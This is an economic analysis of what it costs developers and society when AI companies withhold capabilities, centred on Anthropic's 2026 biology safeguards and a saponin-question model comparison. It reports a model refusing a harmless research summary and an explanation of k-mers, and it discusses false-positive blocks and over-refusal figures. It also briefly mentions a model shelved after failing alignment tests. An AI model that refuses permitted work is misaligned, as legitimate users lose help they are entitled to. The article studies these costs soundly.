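# Private and social costs of withholding AI capabilities

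## What a withheld AI capability costs, and to whom

A withheld capability is something an AI model can do that its developer denies to some or all users because it could also help someone cause serious harm. In the main recent case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted biology and cybersecurity work on its strongest systems in 2026. Even when such a restriction is the right decision, the developer gives up income, and people with legitimate purposes go without research, treatments or security work that the model could have helped them finish. Economists call the developer's own loss the private cost and the loss to everyone, including the developer, the social cost, and either can be larger.

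In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wanted a summary of how saponin works in clinical metagenomics, a way of diagnosing infections by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample. Most of that DNA is human. Laboratories can break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like compound from plants, then use an enzyme to digest the DNA that spills out, which leaves mostly microbial DNA to sequence. Quick and a colleague, Bede Constantinides, had been discussing an answer on the subject from Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, and decided to compare several models on the task. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports the results. The newer and more capable Opus 5.5 refused the request on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 produced a report for $2.15, which Quick graded at 75%. Two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download,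 Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each earned 85% at their highest settings, for $0.99 and $0.05 respectively.

In that comparison, the request to Opus 5.5 ended in a refusal. On Fable 5, a stronger model, Anthropic has instead automatically sent riskier biology requests to a weaker model since the launch in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Who loses and who gains

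Anthropic loses any profit it would have made on the withheld answer. It may lose more later, since Quick and Constantinides advise researchers in fields that trigger the safeguards to keep a backup model.

The biologist loses the difference between the answer he would have had and the best one he can get elsewhere, plus the time he spends looking for it. The size of that difference is unknown here because nobody has seen the report Opus 5.5 would have written. If that report would have earned about 85%, Quick lost very little. The comparison covers one question, and the person who wrote the question also graded the answers, so it is a poor basis for ranking the models, but it does show that a usable replacement can cost a few cents.

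The refusal may also harm patients nobody can identify. Suppose a better report would have led the laboratory to a better protocol six months sooner. Part of the harm then falls on someone whose infection the old protocol missed during those months, even though that person never bought anything from Anthropic or heard of the model.

The gain goes to the competitor that takes the customer. With an open-weight model, the business that runs the model on its own computers can earn the margin, even if another company trained it. Quick and Constantinides, for example, paid through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. The margin is tiny on a five-cent answer, but it would not be on a research institute's annual contract.

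### The basic terms

The examples in this table are invented, and most of them concern one imaginary biologist.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost (P) | The profit a developer gives up by withholding a capability | The biologist cancels a subscription that earned the developer $60 a month after computing costs |
| User surplus | What a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it | She pays $100 a month for a model that is worth $250 to her, a surplus of $150 |
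| Spillover | A benefit that reaches people who are neither the developer nor its customers | Patients get a more accurate test because her research went faster |
| Rivals' gain | The profit competitors make from customers who leave because of the restriction | Another company now earns $60 a month from her |
| Social cost (C) | The benefits lost to everyone, developer included, before counting any harm avoided | The developer, the biologist and the patients lose more, taken together, than the rival gains |
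| Avoided harm (H) | The expected damage that withholding prevents, allowing for users who turn to other models | A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion attack disappears, which is worth $1 million |

Most of this is standard economics under plainer names. In its guidelines for analyzing the costs and benefits of regulations, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines social cost as the sum of all the opportunity costs that a rule creates. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative someone gives up. User surplus is what economists call consumer surplus. A spillover is a positive externality, a benefit to a third party that the decision-makers have no financial reason to consider.

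The textbook example of an externality is pollution. In the guidelines' appendix on economic theory, EPA (2024) describes a factory whose smoke makes its neighbours ill. The factory does not pay for the illness, so it produces too much. Much writing on AI deals with externalities of this kind. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) look at developers that shift costs onto others, such as residents who pay higher electricity bills because of a nearby data centre. Withholding a capability involves two externalities with opposite effects. The developer receives only part of the benefit its model produces, which gives it a reason to withhold too much, but it also bears only part of the damage a misused model could do, which gives it a reason to release too much. Which effect is stronger depends on the capability, and the terms in the table are meant to help determine that.

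### Lost revenue, lost profit and transfers

Lost revenue is usually the easiest figure to find, but it overstates the developer's loss. The imaginary biologist pays $100 a month, and her requests use $40 worth of computing. When she cancels, the developer loses $100 in revenue but saves $40 in computing, so its private cost is $60 a month. This excludes the money spent on training the model, which is gone whether she stays or leaves. EPA likewise measures producers' benefit as revenue minus the costs that vary with output.

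The gap between lost revenue and lost profit depends on the cost of serving one more request. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) puts that cost near zero for language models, which would make almost all the lost revenue lost profit. That seems about right for a short chat, but not for an agent that spends several minutes finding and reading papers, as the models did for Quick. If a developer is short of computing capacity, it can sell the capacity the biologist would have used to a programmer instead, so it may lose almost nothing.

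Some customers still pay when their request is blocked. When a Fable 5 request falls back to an Opus model, Anthropic charges for the answer at that model's rates, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic then loses only the difference in profit between the two answers.

The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), defines an economic transfer as money that passes from one party to another with no good or service in return, such as a tax or a fine. The payer loses exactly what the recipient gains, so the transfer by itself leaves society neither richer nor poorer. When a sale moves to a rival, the profit behaves like a transfer, because one company's owners have it instead of another's. The sale as a whole does not fit the definition exactly, because the customer receives a service and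 the rival uses computing to provide it.

Suppose the biologist moves to a rival that also charges $100 and spends $40 to serve her, but whose weaker model is worth only $220 to her.

- The original developer loses $60 of profit.
- The biologist's surplus falls from $150 to $120, so she loses $30.
- The rival gains $60 of profit.

Leaving patients aside, society loses $30 a month, because the value of the service to the customer falls from $250 to $220. The $60 goes to the rival, so society doesn't lose it. An analyst who added up the losses but left out the rival's gain would report $90, three times the true figure. If there were no rival and the customer had to do without the service, society would lose the full $60 and the full $150, a total of $210, which is seven times the loss when she can switch.

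Price differences work similarly. If Opus 5.5 would have cost Quick about as much as Opus 5 did, moving to DeepSeek would save him roughly $2.10. Anthropic loses more revenue than its rival gains, and Quick keeps much of the difference.

Rivals gain only because companies charge more than it costs them to serve one more customer. If competition had pushed prices down to that cost, the rival would gain nothing when the biologist arrived and the developer would lose nothing when she left. The social cost also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The Green Book normally counts only those of UK residents. A US agency that counted only Americans would treat profit moving from Anthropic to a Chinese company as a real loss. Social cost as defined above includes everyone, wherever they live, so the Chinese company's gain offsets Anthropic's loss. Anthropic's shareholders still lose that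 profit, so the private cost of a decision can exceed its social cost.

Withholding an AI capability can cost society much more or much less than it costs the developer. In two hypothetical cases, a year-long restriction costs the developer $200 million. When the withheld capability is for coding and has close rivals, society loses only $50 million, because programmers can switch to another company's model and most of the developer's loss becomes other companies' profit. When it is for biology research, society loses $1,580 million, because biologists have no good replacement and patients also bear losses that no company's accounts record.

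### Why avoided harm stays on a separate line

None of these figures accounts for the reason for withholding. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic withholds capabilities because misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic and useful work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Its example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A model that helps with such a project could also help a poisoner, so blocking a request can both prevent a crime and keep a medicine from being developed.

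The harm an AI restriction prevents, such as crime, is better counted as a benefit than subtracted from the restriction's costs at the start. EPA concedes that the choice between the two is partly arbitrary, provided the analyst is consistent. Its own practice is to estimate a rule's costs without subtracting the reduction in pollution, count that reduction as a benefit, and subtract one total from the other at the end. This practice suits AI restrictions because evidence about lost benefits comes from things people can observe, such as prices, hours of work and the quality of replacement models, while evidence about avoided harm concerns rare events that may never have happened. A single net figure of zero could also describe either a restriction with almost no costs or benefits or one that sacrifices a billion dollars of medicine to prevent a billion dollars of expected deaths and damage,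 and those two need very different amounts of attention. Reporting costs and benefits separately also makes it harder to count the same harm twice.

Withholding a capability can be right even when the social cost is large. In the invented biology case, society gives up $1,580 million in benefits. If the restriction removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that would do $2 trillion of damage, it avoids $2,000 million in expected harm, and withholding is the better choice. If it removes only a 1-in-10,000 chance of the same pandemic, it avoids $200 million in expected harm, and withholding is a bad mistake.

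A small private cost does not show that withholding was right. A developer might earn almost nothing from the few laboratories that study a neglected tropical disease, so it could block their questions without a noticeable loss. If answering those questions would not help an attacker, blocking them hurts patients without improving safety.

A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so its classifiers (small AI systems that screen requests) also block a margin of requests that are very probably innocent. Some of these false positives are therefore needed to catch the disguised requests and are not pure loss. How many are justified is an empirical question. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passes to a weaker model by about 85% in its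 own tests, while continuing to block professional research it considers dual-use.

The availability of substitute models affects both how much society loses when a capability is withheld and how much protection it gains. If DeepSeek can explain saponin to Quick for five cents, it can explain it to anyone, so a refusal by Opus 5.5 causes little loss and provides little protection. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else. If that assessment is correct, the lack of a substitute increases both the danger of releasing the model and the loss from withholding it. Decisions are hardest when both are large, because an error in estimating either can reverse the answer.

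### The order of work

The steps below run from what is easiest to establish to what is most open to dispute.

1. **State the restriction.** An analyst has to know who loses which ability, for how long, and what they use instead. That replacement is the substitute, and it may be a weaker model, a rival's model or human labour. Some users may keep the capability through vetted access, which means that the developer releases it only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, describes an arrangement of this kind for organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.
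2. **Estimate the developer's loss.** The figure to look for is profit, after allowing for customers who accept the weaker model and for computing that the developer can sell to someone else.
3. **Estimate the losses of users and the public.** User surplus and spillovers belong here. The spillovers are the hardest part to measure and, in medicine, probably the largest.
4. **Compare the two.** Social cost combines the losses of the developer, its users and third parties, less rivals' gain. Private cost divided by social cost is the captured share (P/C). A low share means that the developer feels little of what its decision costs, and a share above one means that it feels more than society does.
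5. **Bring in harm.** Withholding is worthwhile for society when avoided harm exceeds social cost. The developer's own choice also depends on the borne share, the part of the expected harm that it expects to pay for itself through courts, lost reputation or its own concern.
6. **Choose an instrument.** Governments can change the developer's decision by making it liable for damage, by paying it or by giving it orders. Faivre and Cen insist that a tax has to match the particular harm and the aim of the policy, and warn that a careless one can burden the wrong people. Subsidies carry a similar risk. In the invented coding case, a government that paid the developer $200 million to lift its restriction would spend most of the money on moving customers back from its rivals.

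## Stating what is withheld and what users have instead

Before estimating the cost of a restriction, an analyst should write down which capability the developer withholds, which users lose it, over what period, and what those users turn to instead. A careless mistake in any of these carries through to the total.

Suppose the imaginary biologist works at an institute with 100 biologists, each of whom has 20 research tasks a year that a withheld model would help with. A task finished with that model is worth $1,000 to the institute after paying for the model, and a task finished with the best replacement is worth $800. The institute loses $200 on each of 2,000 tasks, or $400,000 a year. The table changes one entry at a time. The figures are invented and leave out the developer's profit and any benefit to patients.

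| Entry changed | New assumption | Institute's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | $400,000 |
| Capability | The block also covers 1,000 elementary questions per biologist, and the replacement's answers are worth 10 cents less each | $410,000 |
| Users | 30 of the 100 biologists have vetted access | $280,000 |
| Period | The restriction lasts six months | $200,000 |
| Substitute | There is none, and the tasks go undone | $2,000,000 |
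| Substitute | The replacement is just as good | $0 |

The choice of substitute moves the total furthest.

### Forms of withholding

The broadest form of withholding is to keep a whole model from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. The main worry was hacking, but a company that wanted the model for tax research couldn't use it either. Most such users waited about two months, until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with some subjects blocked, at less than half the price.

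Blocking a model only on certain subjects denies users much less than withholding the whole model. Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. A tax adviser kept nearly all of the model's value, while a virologist may have lost most of it. Because the loss falls on a small group, an average over all users will barely show it.

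A developer can also shelve a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The danger came more from the model's own conduct than from malicious users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the successor can do everything the shelved model could, customers lost only a few weeks of access. The value of those weeks is hard to estimate because the public never used the shelved model.

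The conditions for vetted access can be narrow. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, which request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. It also acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". A two-person laboratory with no service agreement is ineligible, however harmless its work. For security professionals, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access, so a statement of what is withheld may need more than one entry for "vetted users".

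A developer's own scientists may still have a capability that its customers lose. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model blocked life-science research for customers. If that work leads to a medicine, patients still get it, so an analyst should not count that medicine among the losses from withholding.

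### Biology on Fable 5, June to December 2026

Anthropic had long used classifiers to stop its models from answering a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering most biology and chemistry requests and sent them to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Anthropic said it widened the block because well-resourced attackers might seek help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. They outperformed specialized protein models without being trained for the task. Gene-therapy companies could use this skill, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

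Anthropic knew that the block would stop much harmless work. In August it explained that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model. Waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

That explanation gives the analyst a second baseline. Relative to a Fable 5 that answers everything, biologists lose the difference between Fable's answers and the weaker model's. Relative to a release two months later, the block takes nothing from biologists during those months, because they would have had only the weaker model anyway, and programmers get the better model two months earlier. Social cost, as defined earlier, requires the comparison with unrestricted release. The comparison with delay shows whether a crude filter was a better way to withhold the capability than waiting. Anthropic could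 also have launched with a narrower filter, but it judged the risk of misuse too great.

After the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with some safeguards lifted, for all customers. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported the return of both models on July 3. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the US government had lifted export controls. The days when nobody could use Fable 5 don't belong in the cost of its biology block. In the same weeks, biologists also gained Claude Science, a workbench for analyzing data and preparing manuscripts that ran on models such as Opus 4.8 and required no special access.

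Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions. Later complaints were more practical, with users reporting that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. An interrupted session can set a user back more than a weaker answer would, because the user may have to start the work again elsewhere.

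Anthropic cut biology handovers by 85% in August by rewriting the rules that tell the classifier what to block. It described benign uses in detail, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the change more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower wording fits better with what remained blocked. Patients could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, but it still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

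By August, the weaker model had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Opus 5 is probably better at virology, and if so, a virologist lost less in August than in June, even though the block on virology had not changed. On August 27, Anthropic opened 10,000 one-year seats for scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions. Standard seats were free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. Biologists and chemists on the plan still got only Opus models for their research. An analyst should subtract the discount from the loss caused by the restriction only if Anthropic offered the discount because of the restriction, which seems doubtful because the plan was open to every science.

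Professional researchers can also get access through the Life Sciences Verification Program, whose members use Mythos models with safeguards designed for research and development. At the June launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to join a program of this kind within weeks. By August 27, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. In September, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations while working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners.

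On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations with beneficial biomedical projects to apply through the "recently expanded" program. As of early December 2026, Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but has strong biology safeguards, and life scientists who want the same model with fewer blocks still have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Both versions cost the same per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. The added burden on a laboratory is therefore the paperwork and the wait, and a laboratory that Anthropic turns down still lacks the withheld capabilities.

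To estimate how much vetted access reduces the loss, an analyst needs to know what share of the blocked work the participants do. Anthropic announced the first participants without saying how many there were, but even a headcount would not give that share. In the institute example, vetted access for 30 of 100 biologists cuts the loss by 30% because all 100 have the same amount of affected work. If those 30 did nearly all the virology, vetted access would remove almost all of the loss.

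A single annual figure for "biology on Fable" would cover several different restrictions. From June to early August, almost everyone with a biology question lost access. After that, the restriction mainly affected professionals, and from late August a few of them could get around it.

### What the saponin test can show

In the saponin comparison that Constantinides and Quick published on bede.im, the refusal came from the newest Opus model, not Fable 5. Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards than earlier Opus models, so a biologist who switched from Fable to the latest Opus could be blocked again.

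Quick asked each model to research how saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes and why the method works best in a very salty solution. The two researchers chose the question partly because scientists have published little on the mechanism and the answer is counterintuitive. They ran some models at two effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before answering. The table gives Quick's grade and the cost of each run.

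| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused, $0.02 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75%, $2.15 | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 75%, $0.61 | 85%, $0.99 |
| GLM 5.3 | 70%, $0.30 | 75%, $0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70%, $0.07 | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60%, $0.04 | 85%, $0.05 |

The four models below Opus 5 are open-weight, and their grades range from 60% to 85%. Two of them beat Opus 5, but only at maximum effort, and nobody ran Opus 5 at that setting. At high effort, Opus 5 tied for the best grade. DeepSeek's model scored 25 points higher with more effort, which cost one extra cent. Its cheaper report missed how salt disrupts chromatin, the packed form of DNA in human cells, although Quick had asked specifically about salt. With only one run at each setting, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra effort rather than luck.

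Quick found the factual accuracy high in every report. The grades differed mostly because some models were worse at spotting weak evidence. For example, some repeated a claim that saponin methods cannot detect RNA viruses and cited a study that had not tested any RNA viruses. A specialist would catch that but a student might not, so a report that is a good substitute for a specialist can be a risky one for a student.

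For one question, a usable replacement was available for between four cents and a dollar and in less than half an hour. This case is evidence against the claim that the refusal left biologists with nothing.

One question is very weak evidence of how often Opus 5.5 refuses. A model that refused one such question in 20 would still have a 5% chance of refusing the one in the test. Constantinides also found the safeguards erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA *k* letters long) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. The test also doesn't show what the refused answer was worth, or how well open-weight models design proteins, which is a different skill from reviewing papers.

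Quick's expertise makes him a good judge of this subject, but a second expert might weigh the missing salt mechanism differently. A stronger test would use perhaps 50 tasks from the recent work of several laboratories, and graders who did not know which model had written each answer. A laboratory in the verification program could include Mythos in the test and directly measure what people outside the program are missing.

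### Choosing the substitute

The right substitute is whatever the user would turn to instead, which may not be the model the developer hands the request to and can differ between users. Mythos 5.1 took days to make seven open-source biology models run up to 2.5 times faster. Anthropic says a team of engineers would normally need weeks for this and that academic laboratories often cannot afford such a team. A drug company without access to Mythos can pay the engineers and wait the extra weeks, while a university laboratory that cannot afford them keeps using the slower software.

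Analysts who assume that users have no substitute count the full value of every blocked task, which overstates the loss fivefold in the institute example. Developers' announcements make this mistake easy because they describe what a new model achieved and seldom what a biologist would have achieved with last year's model. Advocates of a restriction are more likely to assume a perfect substitute. They can cite DeepSeek's five-cent report and put the loss at zero, but that report covers only one question about published papers.

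Between those extremes the evidence is thin, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reported in June that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. A preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, so those wins could reflect small differences in quality or include a hypothesis that starts a new line of research.

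Scores on a protein-design test are much closer. The task is to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is an early step in developing many drugs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. But the Opus score comes from a run without safeguards, and ordinary users get Opus 5.5 with them. If the safeguards block the task, an unvetted biologist has to turn to a rival's model or a specialized design tool, and the 2.5-point gap is irrelevant to them. An analyst should therefore test a substitute in the form that users can actually get.

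### Blocked requests and blocked work

Developers can easily count handovers, so public statements tend to include those counts. At the launch of Fable 5, more than 95% of sessions involved no handover, according to Anthropic. That figure covers all users and subjects. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could have interrupted every one of those sessions without making the statement false.

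Benchmark averages also obscure the loss. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The two are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. A loss of 0.7 points across all the tasks is trivial for science as a whole, but it may mean that the model is useless for the main part of a toxicologist's job.

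The number of blocked requests can also fall sharply while the loss hardly changes. Suppose the invented institute has 2,000 research tasks and 100,000 elementary questions a year, each taking one request. If the developer improves its filter and unblocks 85% of the requests, all of them elementary, blocked requests drop from 102,000 to 15,300, but the institute's loss only drops from $410,000 to about $401,000. The real figures for Fable 5 may be quite different, since a better answer can be worth far more than ten cents to a worried patient. Still, an 85% cut in handovers does not show that the cost of the restriction fell by 85%, or even by half.

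The number of blocked requests is also a poor measure because it doesn't track how much work is lost. If a researcher rewords a blocked question five times, five blocked requests are counted for one piece of blocked work. An agent blocked in the third hour of a project adds only one to the count, though its user may lose the whole afternoon.

Counts of blocked requests also miss people who never ask. A virologist who read about the June block and went straight to another company's model does not appear in Anthropic's logs. As more researchers learn which subjects a model will not handle, they stop asking about them, and the count falls even if the restriction hinders them as much as before. Someone who keeps a backup model, as Constantinides and Quick advise, may soon start with the backup.

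Applications to the verification program reveal some of this hidden demand, but only from organizations that expect to qualify. A developer could also compare how much biologists and physicists use the same model, although the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the block. A survey can reach researchers who never tried the model. The questions should cover which recent tasks they would have given it and what they used instead, because many people who never asked the model for help had no use for it.

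## Estimating the developer's loss

Nobody can observe the profit a developer would have made without a restriction, so an analyst has to estimate the private cost by adding up its parts. These include losses, such as sales that never happen and customers who leave, and gains that sometimes cancel the losses.

### From lost revenue to lost profit

In the hypothetical biology case, the developer loses $500 million in revenue but avoids $300 million in serving costs, mostly for computing, so its private cost is $200 million. The table shows one way to reach that total, assuming serving costs of 60 cents per dollar of sales.

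| Invented source of loss | Lost revenue | Serving costs saved | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay but take blocked work elsewhere | $180 million | $108 million | $72 million |
| Customers leave altogether | $220 million | $132 million | $88 million |
| Sales are slow to recover after the restriction ends | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Total | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million |

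Customers who stay may still pay for a weaker model's answers, so their row counts only the drop in what they spend.

When customers leave because of blocked requests, the developer also loses its profit on the requests it was willing to answer. For example, a biologist might use a model mostly for writing code and grant applications, but cancel because it won't discuss viruses.

Sales recover slowly because switching requires buyers to test a new model on their own tasks and adapt their software to it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their move to a better alternative. A customer who has left has to repeat the testing and adaptation to return.

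The developer's lost profit depends as much on its gross margin as on the lost revenue. Before Anthropic's financial filing became public, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate the company's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, $500 million in lost sales would mean $220 million in lost profit. At the 60% that Zhang and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, the lost profit would be $300 million. Both margins are averages over many kinds of work, so the margin on biologists' requests may differ.

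An analyst can't detect a loss of this size in a company's total revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A loss of $500 million a year would be less than 1% of a year's revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz considers 45% growth slow for Anthropic and attributes it mainly to stronger competition and unpopular models. The biology safeguards could also have reduced revenue, but no one could isolate their effect from these figures.

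Anthropic's behaviour is weak evidence that safeguards cost it sales. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had announced roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, alongside the cut in biology interventions. Axios called this a commercially friendly note. But a developer would want fewer false positives even if no customer left over them.

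Withholding may also slow a developer's learning. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the immediate benefits to companies of publishing their models' weights cover less than half of the immediate costs. They argue that companies publish anyway because they learn from outsiders who adapt the models, and then build better ones. A company that sells access to a closed model learns less this way, so the estimate does not apply directly. But a developer that turns virologists away still loses the chance to see where its model fails at virology.

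### How quickly a model loses its market

A trained model doesn't wear out, but it loses customers when a better one appears. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens using weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organization.

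A version counted as "frontier" if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of those available. Each version's share of all spending on paid models was tracked from the fourth week after launch, by which time early customers had set it up. The median frontier version lost half its starting share within the next 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. After a year it had about 4% of that share left.

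Zhang and colleagues attribute 84% of the first-year loss to newer models from rivals and 14% to the developer's own newer models. The share from the developer's own models rises to about a third if its models compete with each other more closely than with rivals' models. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. The split is uncertain because it comes from only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year, but rivals' releases are the main cause under most of the assumptions the researchers tried.

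A delay therefore removes a model's best weeks of sales. Suppose a developer holds a finished model back for 12 weeks while rivals keep improving. If the market stays the same size and the model's sales would halve every 12 weeks, the delay costs half the revenue the model would have earned. Spreading that revenue evenly over 16 months, the median time developers keep a version in service, would put the loss at only 17%.

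Market growth reduces this loss because later weeks are worth more. If total spending grows 3.5-fold in a year, which is close to the paper's figures for recent revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, the same delay costs about a third.

The rate also depends on what customers use the model for. The table below shows the half-life of frontier versions' share of the text processed on OpenRouter in each category. The last column applies the arithmetic above to these half-lives, again assuming a market of constant size.

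| Use | Half-life | Sales lost to a 12-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 60% |
| Science | 15 weeks | 43% |
| Finance | 19 weeks | 35% |
| Legal work | 22 weeks | 31% |
| Health | 38 weeks | 20% |

A short delay is therefore most expensive for a coding model. The health figure probably understates the speed of decline, because customers there were still adopting many versions well into their first year. By the same calculation, a year-long restriction costs the developer about 98% of a version's affected sales in programming, 91% in science, and only about 61% in health.

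These estimates apply best to customers who can leave easily. OpenRouter's buyers are mostly software developers who want the option of switching, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. A drug company with a validated system would probably switch more slowly, and might stay away longer once it had switched.

The average rate may also be wrong for an unusually strong model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to around 40 organizations on April 7, 2026, and released Fable 5 nine weeks later. At a 12-week half-life, a nine-week delay would cost the developer 40% of a model's sales. But Anthropic expected rivals to need six to 12 months to ship comparable models, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies*. If no rival arrives during a delay, the model keeps most of its appeal, and many customers wait or buy the developer's older model in the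 meantime.

A developer that does not sell a model also keeps what it learned from building it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 39% to 50% a year, far more slowly than any single version declines.

### What the developer gets back

The most important gain is usually freed computing capacity. Developers often pay for capacity whether or not they use it, because they commit to it years in advance. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $200 million figure instead assumes that the developer pays only for the computing it uses, so that turning biologists away saves $300 million. In the invented case, the private cost is therefore $500 million minus whatever the developer saves or earns on the computing that biologists would have used.

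| What happens to the computing | Saved or earned | Private cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not buy it | $300 million | $200 million |
| The developer has paid for it and it sits idle | $0 | $500 million |
| Waiting customers take it and pay 10% less than biologists | $450 million | $50 million |
| Waiting customers take it and pay the same | $500 million | $0 |
| Waiting customers take it and pay 10% more | $550 million | −$50 million |

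When a developer has sold all its capacity, serving a biologist means turning away another customer. Programmers and biologists usually pay the same price per token, so a developer that withholds the model from biologists can sell that capacity to someone else and lose almost nothing. The same restriction can therefore cost the developer $500 million or nothing, depending on whether it has spare capacity, even if biologists' demand is the same.

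Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes computing capacity as a possible bottleneck for Anthropic. If new data centres come online late, the company has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity elsewhere. The shortage may last only part of the year. If capacity is full for four months and the developer can buy enough for the other eight, the private cost in the invented case is about $133 million.

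Withholding can also protect a developer from lawsuits after an attack, and the value of that protection depends on the expected liability. It may improve the company's reputation with customers who worry about safety, although the evidence for this is thin. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion in the same week that the company restricted Mythos Preview. That growth came before the restriction could have affected sales, so it doesn't show whether customers rewarded the decision.

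A developer can charge a high price for scarce access. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). If $100 of sales costs $60 to serve, doubling the price raises the profit on the same work from $40 to $140, and the developer can earn as much as before from 29% of the volume. But a developer can raise its price without refusing anyone, so only the extra that buyers pay for exclusivity counts as a gain from withholding. A bank, for example, might pay extra for a head start in finding its own security flaws. By November, Anthropic was charging the same per token for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so any premium in the posted price had gone.

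The same test applies to using a capability inside the firm. A developer can use its own model and sell it too, so the value of internal use normally doesn't enter the calculation. It does when computing is so scarce that serving customers would crowd out the developer's own work, or when selling the model would help rivals enough to hurt the developer. In either case, the private cost of withholding can fall below zero, and the developer would then withhold the capability even if it were harmless.

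### Keeping the best model for the developer's own products

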